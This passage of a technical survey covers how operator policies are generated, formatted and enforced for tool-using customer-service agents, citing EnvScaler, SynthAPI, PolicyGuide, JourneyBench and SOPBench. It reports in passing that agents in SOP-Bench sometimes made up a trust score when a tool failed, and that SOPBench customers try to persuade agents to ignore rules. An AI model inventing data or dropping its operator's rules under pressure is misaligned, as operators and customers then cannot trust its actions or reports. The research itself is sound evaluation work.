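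If the fixed version matches the others on the withheld lineage but fails on revised training procedures, it has learned useful habits but also memorized the old rules. If the names-only version fails in the same way while the rules-only version succeeds, changing the rules is what teaches the agent to read them. If all four versions do equally well on every test, randomization wasn't necessary.

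With about 80 pairs, the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between getting 60% and 80% of pairs fully right. Training runs are short enough to withhold each of the eight lineages in turn. At five hours per run, the four versions would need about 160 GPU-hours, or 480 with three runs of each. The untrained 9B and 27B models should attempt the same pairs, because a pair that the untrained 27B model gets right doesn't require training on procedures.

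## Can whole businesses and their rules be generated for training?

The debt-collection study needed eight base procedures from which a program could produce variants. Other researchers use language models to invent whole businesses, including the records, the tools and the customers' requests. This approach could supply thousands of training domains, but most of these pipelines generate tools and tasks without a policy document. The main exception, EnvScaler, generates about five rules per business, and an agent can usually earn its reward without reading them.

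### How EnvScaler builds a business

Song, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *EnvScaler*, generated 191 businesses and about 7,000 tasks. Each business is a Python program that stores records and offers tools for reading and changing them. The alternative is to have a language model make up the tools' responses during the conversation. Song, Chang and colleagues place SynthTools, a 2025 framework, in that group, and warn that such responses can contradict one another. A program behaves the same way every time. The pipeline has seven steps:

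1. **Theme.** A language model goes through requests in two existing datasets, keeps those that depend on stored records, and infers what kind of business each belongs to. The pipeline then drops near-duplicates.
2. **Database schema and rules.** The model lists what the business has to store and what rules it follows.
3. **Tool code.** The model plans a set of tools, about 19 on average, and writes the code for each with the rules in its prompt.
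4. **Inspection.** For 100 rounds, one model calls the tools with valid or deliberately invalid inputs, and another checks the results against the code. Businesses that pass fewer than 85 rounds are out, which removed 75 of 266.
5. **Records and tasks.** The model fills the database, then writes a demanding request that the records and tools make possible.
6. **Checker.** The model turns the request into a checklist and writes a small program for each item, which examines the final records. The reward is the share of items that pass.
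7. **Filtering.** Before SFT, the researchers remove conversations in which a language model judged the task impossible.

Generating a business costs about $1 and a task about 6 cents, so at these rates the whole collection, including the rejected businesses, would cost around $700.

### Why an agent can ignore EnvScaler's rules

The agent receives the rules along with a description of the business, so EnvScaler generates a very short policy document. In the published example, a messaging service, the rules include that only registered users can send messages and that phone numbers must be valid.

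The tools are supposed to enforce these rules too. If the agent tries to send a message from an unregistered account, it gets an error and can try something else. τ-bench's cancellation tool, by contrast, doesn't enforce the rules, so the agent has to apply them itself.

The checklist comes only from the request, and each item checks whether a requested change happened, so an agent loses no points for also making a change that the rules forbid. The prompt used to generate the tasks also requires each one to be achievable and to change the database. An agent trained on these tasks should therefore never see a request that it ought to refuse outright, whereas about half of τ²-bench's airline tasks depend on preventing a forbidden change. An agent must be able to score close to 100% without reading the rules.

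The messaging service does contain one rule that its tools fail to enforce. The sending tool runs a validity check on the phone number but tests only whether the check ran, not its result, so it will send a message to "12345". An agent that read the rule would refuse to send it. But the number in the example task is valid, so obeying the rule doesn't affect the reward.

One item on that task's checklist can never pass. The request includes archiving a conversation, which the archiving tool does by adding it to a separate list. But the checker looks for an "archived" mark on the conversation itself, and no tool sets one. An agent that does everything right still loses that item's share of the reward. This does limited harm with partial credit, because every attempt loses the same share, but τ-bench's all-or-nothing scoring would make the task unsolvable.

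After SFT and RL on EnvScaler's data, Qwen3-8B gained 13.0 points on the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which tests sequences of tool calls, but only 6.6 points on τ-bench. Song, Chang and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to τ-bench's complex rules, which make its tasks harder to learn.

They also compared EnvScaler with APIGen-MT, a set of 5,000 conversations in the same two businesses as τ-bench. These scores are for Qwen3-4B after SFT without written reasoning.

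| Training data | BFCL multi-turn | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 20.2 |
| APIGen-MT | 3.0 | 33.9 |
| EnvScaler | 17.9 | 18.6 |

Training with APIGen-MT in τ-bench's own airline and shop added almost 14 points on τ-bench and lowered the score elsewhere. Training with EnvScaler in 140 other businesses had the opposite effect. APIGen-MT's gain could come largely from memorized rules, since training and testing used the same rules. EnvScaler's gain on BFCL can't come from memorizing that benchmark's rules, but it doesn't seem to include much skill at applying a policy either.

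### Pipelines without a policy document

Two other pipelines leave out the operator's rules altogether.

| Pipeline | Businesses | Starting point | Written rules for the agent | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EnvScaler | 191 | Requests in existing datasets | About five per business | Programs that check the final records |
| Agent World Model | 1,000 | 100 popular domain names | None among its components | A language model, using a program's findings |
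| EnvFactory | 85 | Documentation found online | None, only a general prompt | Tool calls and final records |

In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write the tasks first, then generate the database and tools needed to complete them. Their 1,000 generated businesses have 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks in total, and each business costs about 57 cents to generate. A program compares the database before and after each attempt, but a language model makes the final judgment on the attempt, because generated software sometimes fails in ways that aren't the agent's fault.

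The tasks assume the user has already logged in, and Wang and colleagues deliberately leave out access control. Their agents therefore get no practice verifying a customer's identity, which service and debt-collection policies usually require.

In *EnvFactory* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one agent searches for documentation of real services, another writes the database and tools, and a third tests them. *EnvFactory* then samples a chain of connected tools and has a model write a request that would need those tools. The prompt for the agent being trained is the same for every business apart from the tools, and covers general conduct, such as asking for missing information. The tool code checks business conditions, such as whether an account has enough money, so the agent discovers them when a tool returns an error.

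Xu and colleagues tested agents from all three pipelines on τ²-bench. Their Agent World Model agent had trained in 526 of the businesses. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each version of Qwen3-8B solved.

| Training | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0 | 43.0 | 21.9 |
| Agent World Model | 30.0 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| EnvScaler | 38.0 | 49.1 | 15.8 |
| EnvFactory | 44.0 | 43.9 | 13.2 |

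No pipeline improved scores in all three domains. EnvFactory's agent solved six more airline tasks than the original model and ten fewer telecom tasks. SFT lowered the telecom score, as it had in MUA-RL, and RL then recovered only one task. The Agent World Model agent had trained in the most businesses and did worst on airline and retail, but the pipelines differ in many other ways, so the number of businesses may not be the reason.

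Like telecom, EnvFactory has tools that only the customer can operate, so unfamiliarity with such tools can't fully explain its drop. Telecom also has a long support manual, and none of these pipelines gives an agent practice at following one. This lack of practice is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it by adding a manual to the generated businesses.

### Apple's scaling study

Should a developer draw a fixed number of generated tasks from a few businesses or many? Szot, Abnar and colleagues at Apple answered this for tools and databases in *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (October 2026). Their pipeline, SynthAPI, generated 458,752 tasks in 64 apps, such as shops, music players and messaging services. They trained 849 models on different selections of these tasks, using Qwen3.5 models with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

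SynthAPI has a stricter filter for unsolvable tasks than EnvScaler. For each task, a language model writes a program to solve it by calling the app's tools. The pipeline keeps the task only if the checker returns "not done" at the start and "done" after the program runs. This filter would have rejected EnvScaler's messaging task, because no sequence of tool calls can satisfy its archiving check. But the same model writes the checker and the solution, so both could contain the same misreading of the request, and the faulty task could still pass.

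The researchers varied four quantities:

- A, the number of apps, and therefore the variety of tools.
- T, the number of different requests per app.
- S, the number of databases in which each request appears.
- D, the amount of data in each database, including irrelevant records.

The number of tasks is N = A × T × S. A stronger model, GLM-5.2, attempted each task up to four times, and the smaller models trained by imitating its first successful attempt.

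The best mix depended on the number of tasks, N. For the 9B model, using 8 apps gave the best results with 64 to 512 tasks, but using all 64 was clearly best from 4,096 tasks upwards. Pairing each request with one database worked best up to 512 tasks, two databases up to 4,096, and four beyond that. Irrelevant records also helped more as N grew. So as the amount of data grows, new tools and new databases become more useful than new requests.

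Szot and colleagues summarize this in a scaling law, which they fit separately for each model size:

P = σ(c₀ + c_A log₂(A × S × D)) × σ(b₀ + b_T log₂ T)^ν

P is a score on AppWorld, a test with simulated phone apps, and on four new SynthAPI apps. It is 0 for the untrained model and 1 for the best results of any model in the study. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the other symbols are fitted constants. The first factor is a ceiling that rises with the variety of tools and data. The second determines how close the model gets to that ceiling as the number of requests per app increases.

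We can compare two ways to use 32,768 tasks on the 9B model, whose fitted constants are c₀ = −0.25, c_A = 0.236, b₀ = −0.41, b_T = 0.495 and ν = 1.46.

| | A | T | S | D | Ceiling | Share of ceiling reached | Predicted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More requests | 32 | 1,024 | 1 | 2 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.75 |
| More variety | 64 | 128 | 4 | 4 | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

With an eighth as many requests per app, the second model falls slightly further short of its ceiling, but the ceiling is much higher. In the actual experiment, the more varied data raised the score from 53.0% to 56.2% on AppWorld's harder tasks and from 56% to 63% on the new apps. The comparison changed A, S and D together, so it can't show how much each contributed. The law assumes that doubling any of them has the same effect.

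The researchers tested the law by fitting it without the largest training runs and then using it to predict those runs' results. Its average error was 0.03, compared with 0.17 for a version that used only the number of tasks.

SynthAPI has no policy document or simulated customer, and the agent's general instructions are the same in every app. Developers therefore can't use the law to work out how many different policies an agent should be trained on.

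The effect of S is still suggestive. A model can learn which actions go with a request if that request always appears with the same database, but if the database changes, the model has to look at the records to find the right product or account. Policy randomization applies the same idea to rules, and SynthAPI could include it by adding a fifth quantity, the number of policies under which each request appears. Varying the policy would be harder than varying the database, because SynthAPI can reuse one checker for all the databases, whereas a new policy can change what the checker should accept.

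### ToolSpace and the banking tasks

*ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collected over 200,000 records of agents using real software and linked two tools when, for example, one call used another's output or changed the same object. The pipeline follows these links to build long chains of tool calls, often across several services. It runs each chain, has a language model write a request that the chain would fulfill, and keeps the task only if the chain passes every check when repeated from the start. The collection covers 804 environments and 34,376 training examples. The pipeline doesn't generate a policy document.

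SFT on this data raised Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's score on τ³-bench's banking tasks from 9.3% to 34.0%, and RL raised it to 42.3%. The agent made these gains without having any operator's rules to apply in training, although the banking domain has hundreds of policy and product documents. Much of the difficulty in banking may therefore lie in carrying out long sequences of searches and changes, not in interpreting the rules. Consistent with this, removing links between tools that change or read the same object lowered the score after SFT from 34.0% to 21.5%, the largest drop for banking in that ablation test.

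More data helped steadily on the whole. With one sixteenth of the training examples, the banking score was 20.6%. Adding environments helped banking more slowly than it helped AutomationBench, a test of office workflows:

- On AutomationBench, going from one sixteenth to one eighth of the environments raised the score from 9.2% to 33.8%.
- On banking, the biggest jump came at the very end, from 19.6% to 34.0% when training used the full set of environments.

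Dong and colleagues suggest that banking relies on a narrower set of tools that change records, and that the most useful environments happened to come late. If so, the kinds of businesses a developer generates may matter as much as the number. They also found that choosing the environments most relevant to a benchmark was hardly better than choosing at random, but they tested this on four other benchmarks, not on banking.

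They also used ToolSpace to make harder versions of the two benchmarks, with longer chains of tool calls and tools from other services. Three experts reviewed the tasks, and at least two had to approve each one.

| Model | AutomationBench, standard | AutomationBench, harder | Banking, standard | Banking, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.2 | 26.3 | 51.5 | 35.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.8 | 24.7 | 46.4 | 29.6 |
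| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 60.5 | 22.3 | 51.3 | 36.9 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 49.7 | 24.0 | 55.2 | 29.6 |

Across the seven models, scores fell by 11 to 38 points on AutomationBench and by 14 to 26 on banking. The standard scores come from a public leaderboard, so differences in setup may account for part of the gap. More importantly, the harder tasks require more tool calls and services, but the researchers didn't set out to make the rules less familiar or more complicated. The drops therefore show that frontier models still struggle with long tasks, but not that they struggle to read policies.

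### How to generate rules with reliable answers

When a language model writes a policy, a request and an answer key separately, the three can easily contradict each other. It is safer to start from a formal version of each rule that a program can apply, and derive both the text and the answer from it.

Barres and colleagues used a similar method for the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. They built each task from single faults, such as airplane mode being on or a SIM card being out of place. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that repair it, and a test that the repair worked. A generator combined compatible faults into 2,285 tasks, from which the researchers selected 114 for the benchmark. The slow mobile data in the FACA example, with four wrong settings on one phone, is a combination of this kind. The solution to each task combines the repairs for its faults, so nobody had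 to work it out by hand.

However, all these tasks use the same telecom policy. The method varies what is wrong with the phone, not what the company allows.

A developer could build policies from parts in the same way. For an airline, one part might be a cancellation window of w hours, and another a list R of reasons that travel insurance covers. A program could then allow a cancellation when

hours since booking ≤ w, or the customer has insurance and the reason is in R

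and otherwise require a refusal. It would draw w and R at random, insert them into the policy's text, and use the same values to calculate the correct final database. With ten rules and four variants of each, there would be 4¹⁰ possible policies, or just over a million.

Rules are harder to combine than faults, because one rule can change what another means. If basic economy tickets are never refundable but insurance covers illness, a sick passenger with an insured basic economy ticket falls under both. The developer has to decide which rule takes precedence and put that decision in both the text and the program. Otherwise, the answer key would contain a rule that the agent can't know.

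The rest of the domain also has to make success depend on following the rules. The tools should accept forbidden actions, a good share of the tasks should end in a refusal, and each request should appear in different tasks under policies that conflict with each other. EnvScaler could adopt all three without changing how it generates databases and tools.

Some existing systems have parts of this design. FlowSpec derives an agent's instructions and its tests from one file, and *Analyzing and Internalizing Complex Policy Documents for LLM Agents* includes a generator that controls how complex each policy is. AutoWebWorld generates websites as finite state machines, which list every state a site can be in and every move between states. According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), this lets a program enumerate the possible paths and verify the results.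 The state machine gives reliable answers about how a website works, but not about an operator's rules, which may forbid the agent from pressing a working cancel button on a booking site.

### When one model writes every policy

A language model that writes hundreds of policies will probably give them a similar length, order and vocabulary. An agent trained on them might learn to handle that style and then do worse on a policy written by a company's lawyers. EnvScaler's businesses average between four and five short rules, while τ-bench's airline policy has baggage tables, exceptions and conditions that depend on one another.

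The content may also be too predictable. If a model invents a rule because it seems sensible, such as requiring a valid phone number, another model can probably guess it without reading the policy document. Such rules have the same weakness as τ-bench's retail policy. Drawing limits and exceptions at random avoids this problem, because a model has no reason to expect a 36-hour window rather than a 30-hour one.

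Song, Chang and colleagues warn that their pipeline's reliance on language models throughout may make the business logic and tasks differ from those of real systems. Szot and colleagues write that their generated content lacks the depth of real email threads and notes. Dong and colleagues sampled 2,000 requests from each of four collections and grouped similar ones. ToolSpace's requests formed 42 groups and EnvScaler's formed 25. This measures the variety of requests, though, and policies on different subjects can still have the same style.

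There is a little evidence that the style of requests matters. Xu and colleagues rewrote generated requests to sound more like people, for example by leaving out details that the agent could work out. In a test with 250 training conversations, the rewritten requests raised BFCL scores by 0.4 to 1.0 points across three model sizes. None of these studies ran a similar test on policies.

Such a test would be fairly simple with formal rules. The developer could train an agent on policies that one model wrote, then test it on a new set of rules written up twice, once by the same model and once by professional policy writers. Both versions would have the same rules and answers, so a lower score on the human version would measure how much the agent relies on the model's writing style. Using several models to write the training policies might reduce that reliance. A rewrite can also change a rule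 by accident, for example by turning "within 36 hours" into "within two days". To catch this, a different model could extract the limits from the finished text, and the pipeline could discard any policy whose limits don't match the original values.

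## Does it matter whether the rules are prose, steps or a graph?

An operator can write the same rule as a paragraph, as numbered steps, or as a graph in which each node is a step and each connection has a condition. An agent that reads its policy should do the same thing in all three cases. In experiments so far, changing the format has had small and inconsistent effects. Software that tracks where the agent is in a procedure produces much larger gains.

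### One refund rule in three forms

A made-up shop might write its refund rule as prose:

> Customers can get a refund within 30 days of delivery, or within 90 days if the item arrived damaged. Verify the customer's identity before discussing an order, and get their agreement to the amount before refunding it.

As numbered steps, the rule could look like this:

1. Verify the customer's identity. If you can't, transfer the customer to a human and stop.
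2. Look up the delivery date. If it was 30 days ago or less, go to step 4. If it was more than 90 days ago, go to step 6.
3. Ask whether the item arrived damaged. If it didn't, go to step 6.
4. State the amount and ask for a yes. If the customer declines, stop.
5. Issue the refund and stop.
6. Refuse the refund.

As a graph, it has seven nodes:

| Node | What the agent does | Where it goes next |
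|---|---|---|
| Identify | Verifies identity | Verified: Date. Not verified: Transfer |
| Date | Looks up the delivery date | 0–30 days: Confirm. 31–90 days: Damage. Over 90 days: Refuse |
| Damage | Asks whether the item arrived damaged | Yes: Confirm. No: Refuse |
| Confirm | States the amount and asks for a yes | Yes: Refund. No: end |
| Refund | Issues the refund | End |
| Refuse | Explains the refusal | End |
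| Transfer | Transfers the customer to a human | End |

Unlike the prose, the steps and the graph include a rule for what to do when verification fails. Converting a prose policy into steps or a graph often forces the author to fill such gaps.

Exceptions are easy to add in prose but also easy to leave unclear. The shop can add "gift cards are never refundable" in one sentence, but it may be unclear whether the rule covers a gift card that arrived damaged. In the graph, the author has to choose where to put the check. If it goes only between Date and Confirm, a damaged gift card on day 45 will reach Confirm through Damage and get a refund. A program can list every path through the graph, though, which helps the author find this mistake.

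Interruptions are harder to handle with a graph than with prose. Suppose the agent has just stated the refund amount and the customer asks whether another order has shipped. Prose rules allow the agent to answer and then return to the refund. The graph has no connection for this question, so either the agent or some software has to remember the position in the graph and return to it. If the customer wants two refunds, it has to remember two positions.

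A graph can also make questions about the rules harder to answer. If a customer asks how long they have to return a damaged item, an agent with the prose can find the answer in one clause. An agent with the graph has to combine the conditions at two nodes, and an agent that sees only the Confirm node can't answer. A request for an exchange falls outside the procedure, so every node needs a default exit for such cases.

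Steps and graphs also impose an order that the operator may not care about. If a customer says in the first message that the item arrived cracked, an agent that follows the steps too literally will ask about it again later. According to *PolicyGuide*, 54.0% of the telecom policy in τ²-bench consists of requirements with a fixed order, compared with only 4.7% of the airline policy and 3.6% of the retail policy. A graph should therefore help most in telecom.

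### The telecom manual as a workflow

The most relevant comparison for customer service is between τ²-bench's two versions of its telecom support manual, the original and the workflow version. Barres and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with both in three settings:

- In the normal setting, the agent guides a simulated customer.
- With no customer, the agent reads a ticket and operates the phone itself.
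- With a ready-made solution, the agent guides a customer but already has the list of tool calls that will fix the problem.

The workflow version slightly improved both models' scores in the first two settings and lowered them in the third. Barres and colleagues don't give the size of these changes in their text. In the normal setting, GPT-4.1 solved 34% of telecom tasks and o4-mini solved 42%. With four runs of each of 114 tasks, a gain of two or three points could easily be chance. Having to guide a customer had a much larger effect, lowering GPT-4.1's score by 18 points and o4-mini's by 25.

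Barres and colleagues suggest that the workflow confused agents that already had the solution. For example, the solution might begin with reseating the SIM card, while the manual begins with checking the status bar. An agent that takes both seriously has to decide which to follow.

The workflow version also adds detail, so this comparison doesn't test format alone. The original manual already has many rules of the form "if the SIM status is missing, ask the customer to reseat the card", so it wasn't ordinary prose to begin with. It is also hard to tell from the paper what changed, because the text its appendix presents as the workflow version repeats the original almost word for word in the sections on cellular service and mobile data.

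Barres and colleagues also describe an older benchmark, FlowBench, which gives models workflows as ordinary text, Python-like pseudocode or flowcharts. According to *PolicyGuide*, even strong models had trouble following those workflows reliably.

### A graph in the prompt and a graph with a tracker

*PolicyGuide* separates the effect of a graph from that of the software that tracks it. GPT-5.4 converted each τ²-bench policy into a graph, and the researchers checked the result against the policy by hand. During a conversation, GPT-5.4 acts as both the agent and a verifier that runs before the agent responds to each customer message.

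The verifier starts from the node where the last check ended. It moves forward until it reaches a node whose requirement the conversation doesn't satisfy, then gives the agent an instruction about that step. A fact such as a delivery date counts only if a tool returned it, but the customer's messages are enough to establish consent. Ordinary code stores a separate position for each open request. It also removes the first unauthorized change that the agent attempts after a customer message, and the verifier then runs again.

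The table gives the number of tasks that the agent solved in all four of its attempts.

| Setup | Airline (50 tasks) | Retail (40 tasks) | Telecom (40 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No graph or verifier | 23 | 23 | 10 |
| Graph in the agent's prompt, no verifier | 24 | 14 | 13 |
| Verifier with the policy text only | 26 | 23 | 14 |
| Verifier with the policy text and the graph | 31 | 29 | 27 |

With the graph alone, the agent performed about the same in airline and telecom but reliably solved nine fewer tasks in retail. Few retail rules have a fixed order, so the graph may have made the agent treat independent conditions as a sequence. The verifier alone helped only slightly.

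The two together helped a lot, especially in telecom. Of the 19 telecom tasks that require a permitted change, the agent reliably solved one in each of the first three setups and 13 in the last. The graph gives the verifier a definite place to resume from, which helps in a long repair.

These are small test sets. On the full set of 114 retail tasks, the complete system reliably solved two more than the agent alone, which isn't a significant difference. On the full telecom set, it reliably solved 70 tasks, compared with 22 for the agent alone.

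The researchers also checked whether telecom agents followed the procedure, for example by diagnosing the fault before trying to fix it and asking for consent. The share of runs that fixed the problem and passed every check rose from 17.5% to 56.2%. The verifier costs about 40 cents per conversation.

Another system, FlowAgent, received the same telecom graph in a text notation for procedures. It left the tracking to the agent, used simpler controls on tool calls, and reliably solved 14 of the 40 tasks. Most of the gain disappeared without the verifier, even though the graph's contents were the same.

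### Showing the agent only the current step

Some systems go further and hide the rest of the procedure from the agent. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduces JourneyBench, a benchmark of 703 conversations about online shopping, telecom and loan applications, and tests this approach on it. A language model drafted 10 procedures as graphs, and five contact-center workers reviewed each one. The workers unanimously approved four graphs, and the benchmark uses three of them.

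Each conversation follows one path through a graph, and the path determines the correct sequence of tool calls. If the agent omits a call, adds one or makes the calls in the wrong order, it scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the share of parameters it filled in correctly. An agent that makes the right three calls with five of six parameters correct scores 0.83, while one that fills in all six correctly but adds a harmless lookup scores 0. This scoring measures adherence much more directly than τ-bench does, but it can penalize sensible behavior.

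The static agent receives the whole procedure in its prompt as if-then statements, along with every tool. The dynamic agent receives only the current node and its tools. After each tool call, a program checks a condition, such as whether the applicant's risk level is acceptable, then selects the next node and replaces the prompt.

Balaji and colleagues made two variants of each ordinary conversation, one in which a tool fails and one in which the customer can't provide a required detail. The table gives the average scores.

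| Model | Agent | Nothing goes wrong | A tool fails | A detail is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Static | 0.871 | 0.511 | 0.309 |
| GPT-4o | Dynamic | 0.873 | 0.857 | 0.530 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Static | 0.720 | 0.326 | 0.263 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Dynamic | 0.718 | 0.816 | 0.414 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Static | 0.234 | 0.285 | 0.240 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Dynamic | 0.504 | 0.776 | 0.453 |
| Llama 3.3 | Static | 0.237 | 0.264 | 0.256 |
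| Llama 3.3 | Dynamic | 0.311 | 0.345 | 0.332 |

When nothing went wrong, the two OpenAI models did equally well whether they saw the whole procedure or one step at a time. Seeing one step at a time helped them in the disrupted conversations, where a call fails or a detail is missing and the agent should stop before any step that depends on it. Static agents, which see the whole procedure, often carried on. A dynamic agent has only the current step's tools, so the software prevents many of these errors.

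Averaged over the three domains, GPT-4o-mini with the dynamic design scored 0.649, higher than GPT-4o with the static design, which scored 0.564. But all four models date from 2024. A current model may handle a failed tool well without help, which would shrink the dynamic design's advantage. Balaji and colleagues work for Observe.AI, which uses the dynamic design to handle over 6,000 calls a day for its clients.

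*SOP-Agent* (2025) also guides a model through a decision graph. With GPT-4, the system reached 99.8% accuracy on the paper's own customer-service benchmark, outperforming an ordinary agent that received the same procedures as bullet points. However, only SOP-Agent had the navigation software, so the difference can't be credited to the graph format. According to the paper, the way its dataset was built also biases such comparisons.

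In *Compile, Then Page*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) compile a procedure into pseudo-code instead of a graph. A program shows the model only the active part, and the model carries out that step.

### Why better compliance may not mean better reading

Following a procedure requires tracking the current step, checking its condition, and choosing the next step. The systems above divide this work differently.

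| Setup | Keeps track of the step | Checks the condition | Chooses the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole policy in the prompt | Agent | Agent | Agent |
| JourneyBench's dynamic agent | Program | Program, using tool results | Program |
| *PolicyGuide* | Program and verifier | Verifier | Verifier, using the graph |

Suppose the shop shortens its ordinary refund window from 30 days to 14. An agent with the whole policy in its prompt has to notice the new number and apply it. With dynamic prompting, someone changes the condition on a connection in the graph, and a program checks the delivery date against it. The model may never see the number. It could have memorized the 30-day window in training and still act correctly, because the program wouldn't send it to the refund step on day 20.

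This is good for the operator, who mainly wants the right customers to get refunds. But it isn't evidence that the model reads its policy. The same model might apply the old refund window if another operator put the rules in an ordinary prompt.

In *PolicyGuide*, a model still has to read each policy, because GPT-5.4 builds the graph from it. The pipeline checks for problems such as unreachable steps and changes that no step authorizes, but a misreading at this stage can affect every later conversation. *PolicyGuide* warns that generated graphs may copy errors from the policy or add restrictions that it doesn't contain. The verifier receives both the policy text and the graph, so if an operator revises the text without rebuilding the graph, the verifier would get two conflicting versions of the rule.

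It would therefore help to test such systems on the same counterfactual pairs twice, once as the complete system and once as the agent with only the document, and to report both scores. If the complete system gets most pairs right and the agent alone doesn't, the operator can still use the system but shouldn't remove the tracker.

### Rules in English and in code

Two benchmarks for standard operating procedures (SOPs) have almost the same name. One of them, SOPBench, began as *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025), with 663 tasks in five domains, including a bank, a library and a department of motor vehicles (DMV). Li and colleagues later expanded it to seven domains and 167 tools.

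SOPBench provides each rule in English for the agent and in code for a program that determines the correct answer. An action can require a single condition, all of several conditions, any one of several, or a chain of conditions checked in order. For example, to schedule a driving test, a person must be at least 16 and have passed the knowledge test. A generator switches these conditions on and off, so the same request is allowed in some tasks and forbidden in others.

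An agent passes only if it takes no forbidden action, leaves the database in the correct state, and makes the required checks before acting. An agent that guesses correctly without looking anything up therefore fails, though τ-bench would usually pass it. In the first version, GPT-4o passed 69% of tasks, and most other models that called tools directly passed between 30% and 50%. Scores fell when conditions were more complex or customers tried to persuade the agent to ignore the rules. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate fell as low as 25% in healthcare.

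SOPBench keeps its rules fixed, but it would be convenient for building counterfactual policies. If a developer changed the minimum age from 16 to 18 in both the English rules and the code, the code would compute the new correct answer.

For Amazon's *SOP-Bench*, a separate benchmark from SOPBench, Nandi, Datta and colleagues (2025) used a language model and human reviewers to write procedures for jobs such as aircraft inspection and content moderation. They made some documents messy by adding background, outdated alternatives and redundant tools. The agent processes a record instead of serving a customer, and the main score is the share of tasks with the correct final result, which is a weaker measure of adherence than SOPBench's score. In one procedure, agents sometimes made up the trust score they needed when their tool failed.

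In the first version, which had 1,811 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded on 27% as an ordinary tool-calling agent and on 48% as a ReAct agent, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls. On aircraft inspection, the tool-calling agent succeeded on 1% of tasks and the ReAct agent on 87%. Both agents used the same model and the same document, so the way the agent worked made a large difference even with the format unchanged.

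Newer models do better. *One Step at a Time* (2026) cites ReAct results of 72.4% for Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on a later version of the benchmark with more than 2,000 tasks. The best result in each domain ranges from 57% to 100%. These models are also well behind current ones.

*One Step at a Time* proposes that difficulty depends mainly on how specific the instructions are, not on how complex the procedure is. In an example from Nandi and colleagues, an early draft of a patient-intake procedure told the agent to calculate a smoking risk index "using preferred methodology". After they supplied a list of the data fields, the new draft named the categories: never, former and current. Numbering the steps or drawing a graph wouldn't have fixed the first draft. Specificity may also explain why the telecom workflow helped slightly, since it added details as well as structure.

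### Training on terms, sequences and graphs

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *FM SO.P*, trained Qwen2.5 models to understand procedures and tested them on SOPBench. The training has three stages, and each keeps the data from the earlier ones:

1. **Terms.** The model learns to prefer an answer with the right term over one with a similar but wrong term, such as "reimbursement" for "refund".
2. **Sequences.** It learns to prefer a correct list of actions over copies with a step moved, removed or added.
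3. **Graphs.** It learns to prefer a correct graph over copies with a loop, a missing condition or a wrong connection.

In every stage, the model gives a score s⁺ to the correct version and a score s⁻ to each wrong one. Training reduces

−log( e^(s⁺) / (e^(s⁺) + Σ e^(s⁻)) )

If a correct version and four wrong ones all have the same score, this loss is log 5, or about 1.61. It approaches zero as the correct version's score rises further above the others.

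The table gives the average pass rate over the seven domains, calculated from the published scores for each domain.

| Model | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.0 | 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32.5 | 39.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 42.4 | 48.3 |

Huang and colleagues report somewhat larger gains of 23.0, 7.8 and 8.7 points. But they average the original models' scores over tasks and the trained models' scores over domains. The percentages also imply that the models attempted different numbers of tasks before and after training, for example 153 and 134 bank tasks. The paper's claim that the trained 7B model matches an untrained 72B model depends on the same difference in averaging. Averaged over domains, the 72B model scores 36.6%, about two points higher.

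The 32B model improved mostly in the bank and hotel domains, by about 16 and 15 points. It barely changed in healthcare and the online marketplace, and got about four points worse in the university domain.

The paper's title refers to "cross-domain SOP understanding", but Huang and colleagues built training data for all seven test domains, so memorized rules could explain some of the gains. Training on six domains and testing on the seventh, as Wen and colleagues did with their guard model, would avoid this problem.

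Adding the graph stage raised the 7B model's average score from 24.5% to 34.3%. Its score rose from 12% to 45% in the university domain and from 6% to 27% in the hotel domain, but fell from 52% to 41% in healthcare. This is the closest thing to a test across formats, because the model was trained on lists of nodes and connections and then tested on rules written in English. However, it had also been trained on text from the same domains, and the graph stage added training data, which might have helped in any format.

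### A test across formats

No one seems to have trained an agent on policies in one format and then tested it on a new company's policy in another. A system like FlowSpec, which produces an agent's instructions from a single file, would make this experiment fairly easy, because a program could print the same procedure as prose, steps or a graph.

A developer could train one agent on numbered steps, a second on prose, and a third on a mixture of steps, prose and graphs, using the same procedures and number of conversations for each. Each agent would then attempt a procedure from a company not seen in training, presented in every format. An agent that follows the new company's steps but not its prose has learned to use one particular format.

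The developer would have to make sure that the versions contain the same rules. In the refund example, the steps include what to do when verification fails, but the prose doesn't. An agent might do better with the steps only because of that extra instruction.

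## What happens when the policy is long or spread over many documents?

The policies in τ-bench are three to five pages long, according to Surge AI, the company behind the PC-parts shop. Many companies have much longer handbooks, or hundreds of help articles, and these cause problems that mostly don't show up with a short policy.

Suppose page 9 of an airline's 60-page handbook allows cancellations within 24 hours of booking, and page 41 excludes group bookings. A customer wants to cancel a group booking after 21 hours. The agent has to do four things:

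- Find the rule on page 9.
- Keep it in mind, even if the conversation first spends 20 messages on baggage.
- Combine it with the exception on page 41.
- Act on the result by refusing, even if the customer insists and the tool would accept the cancellation.

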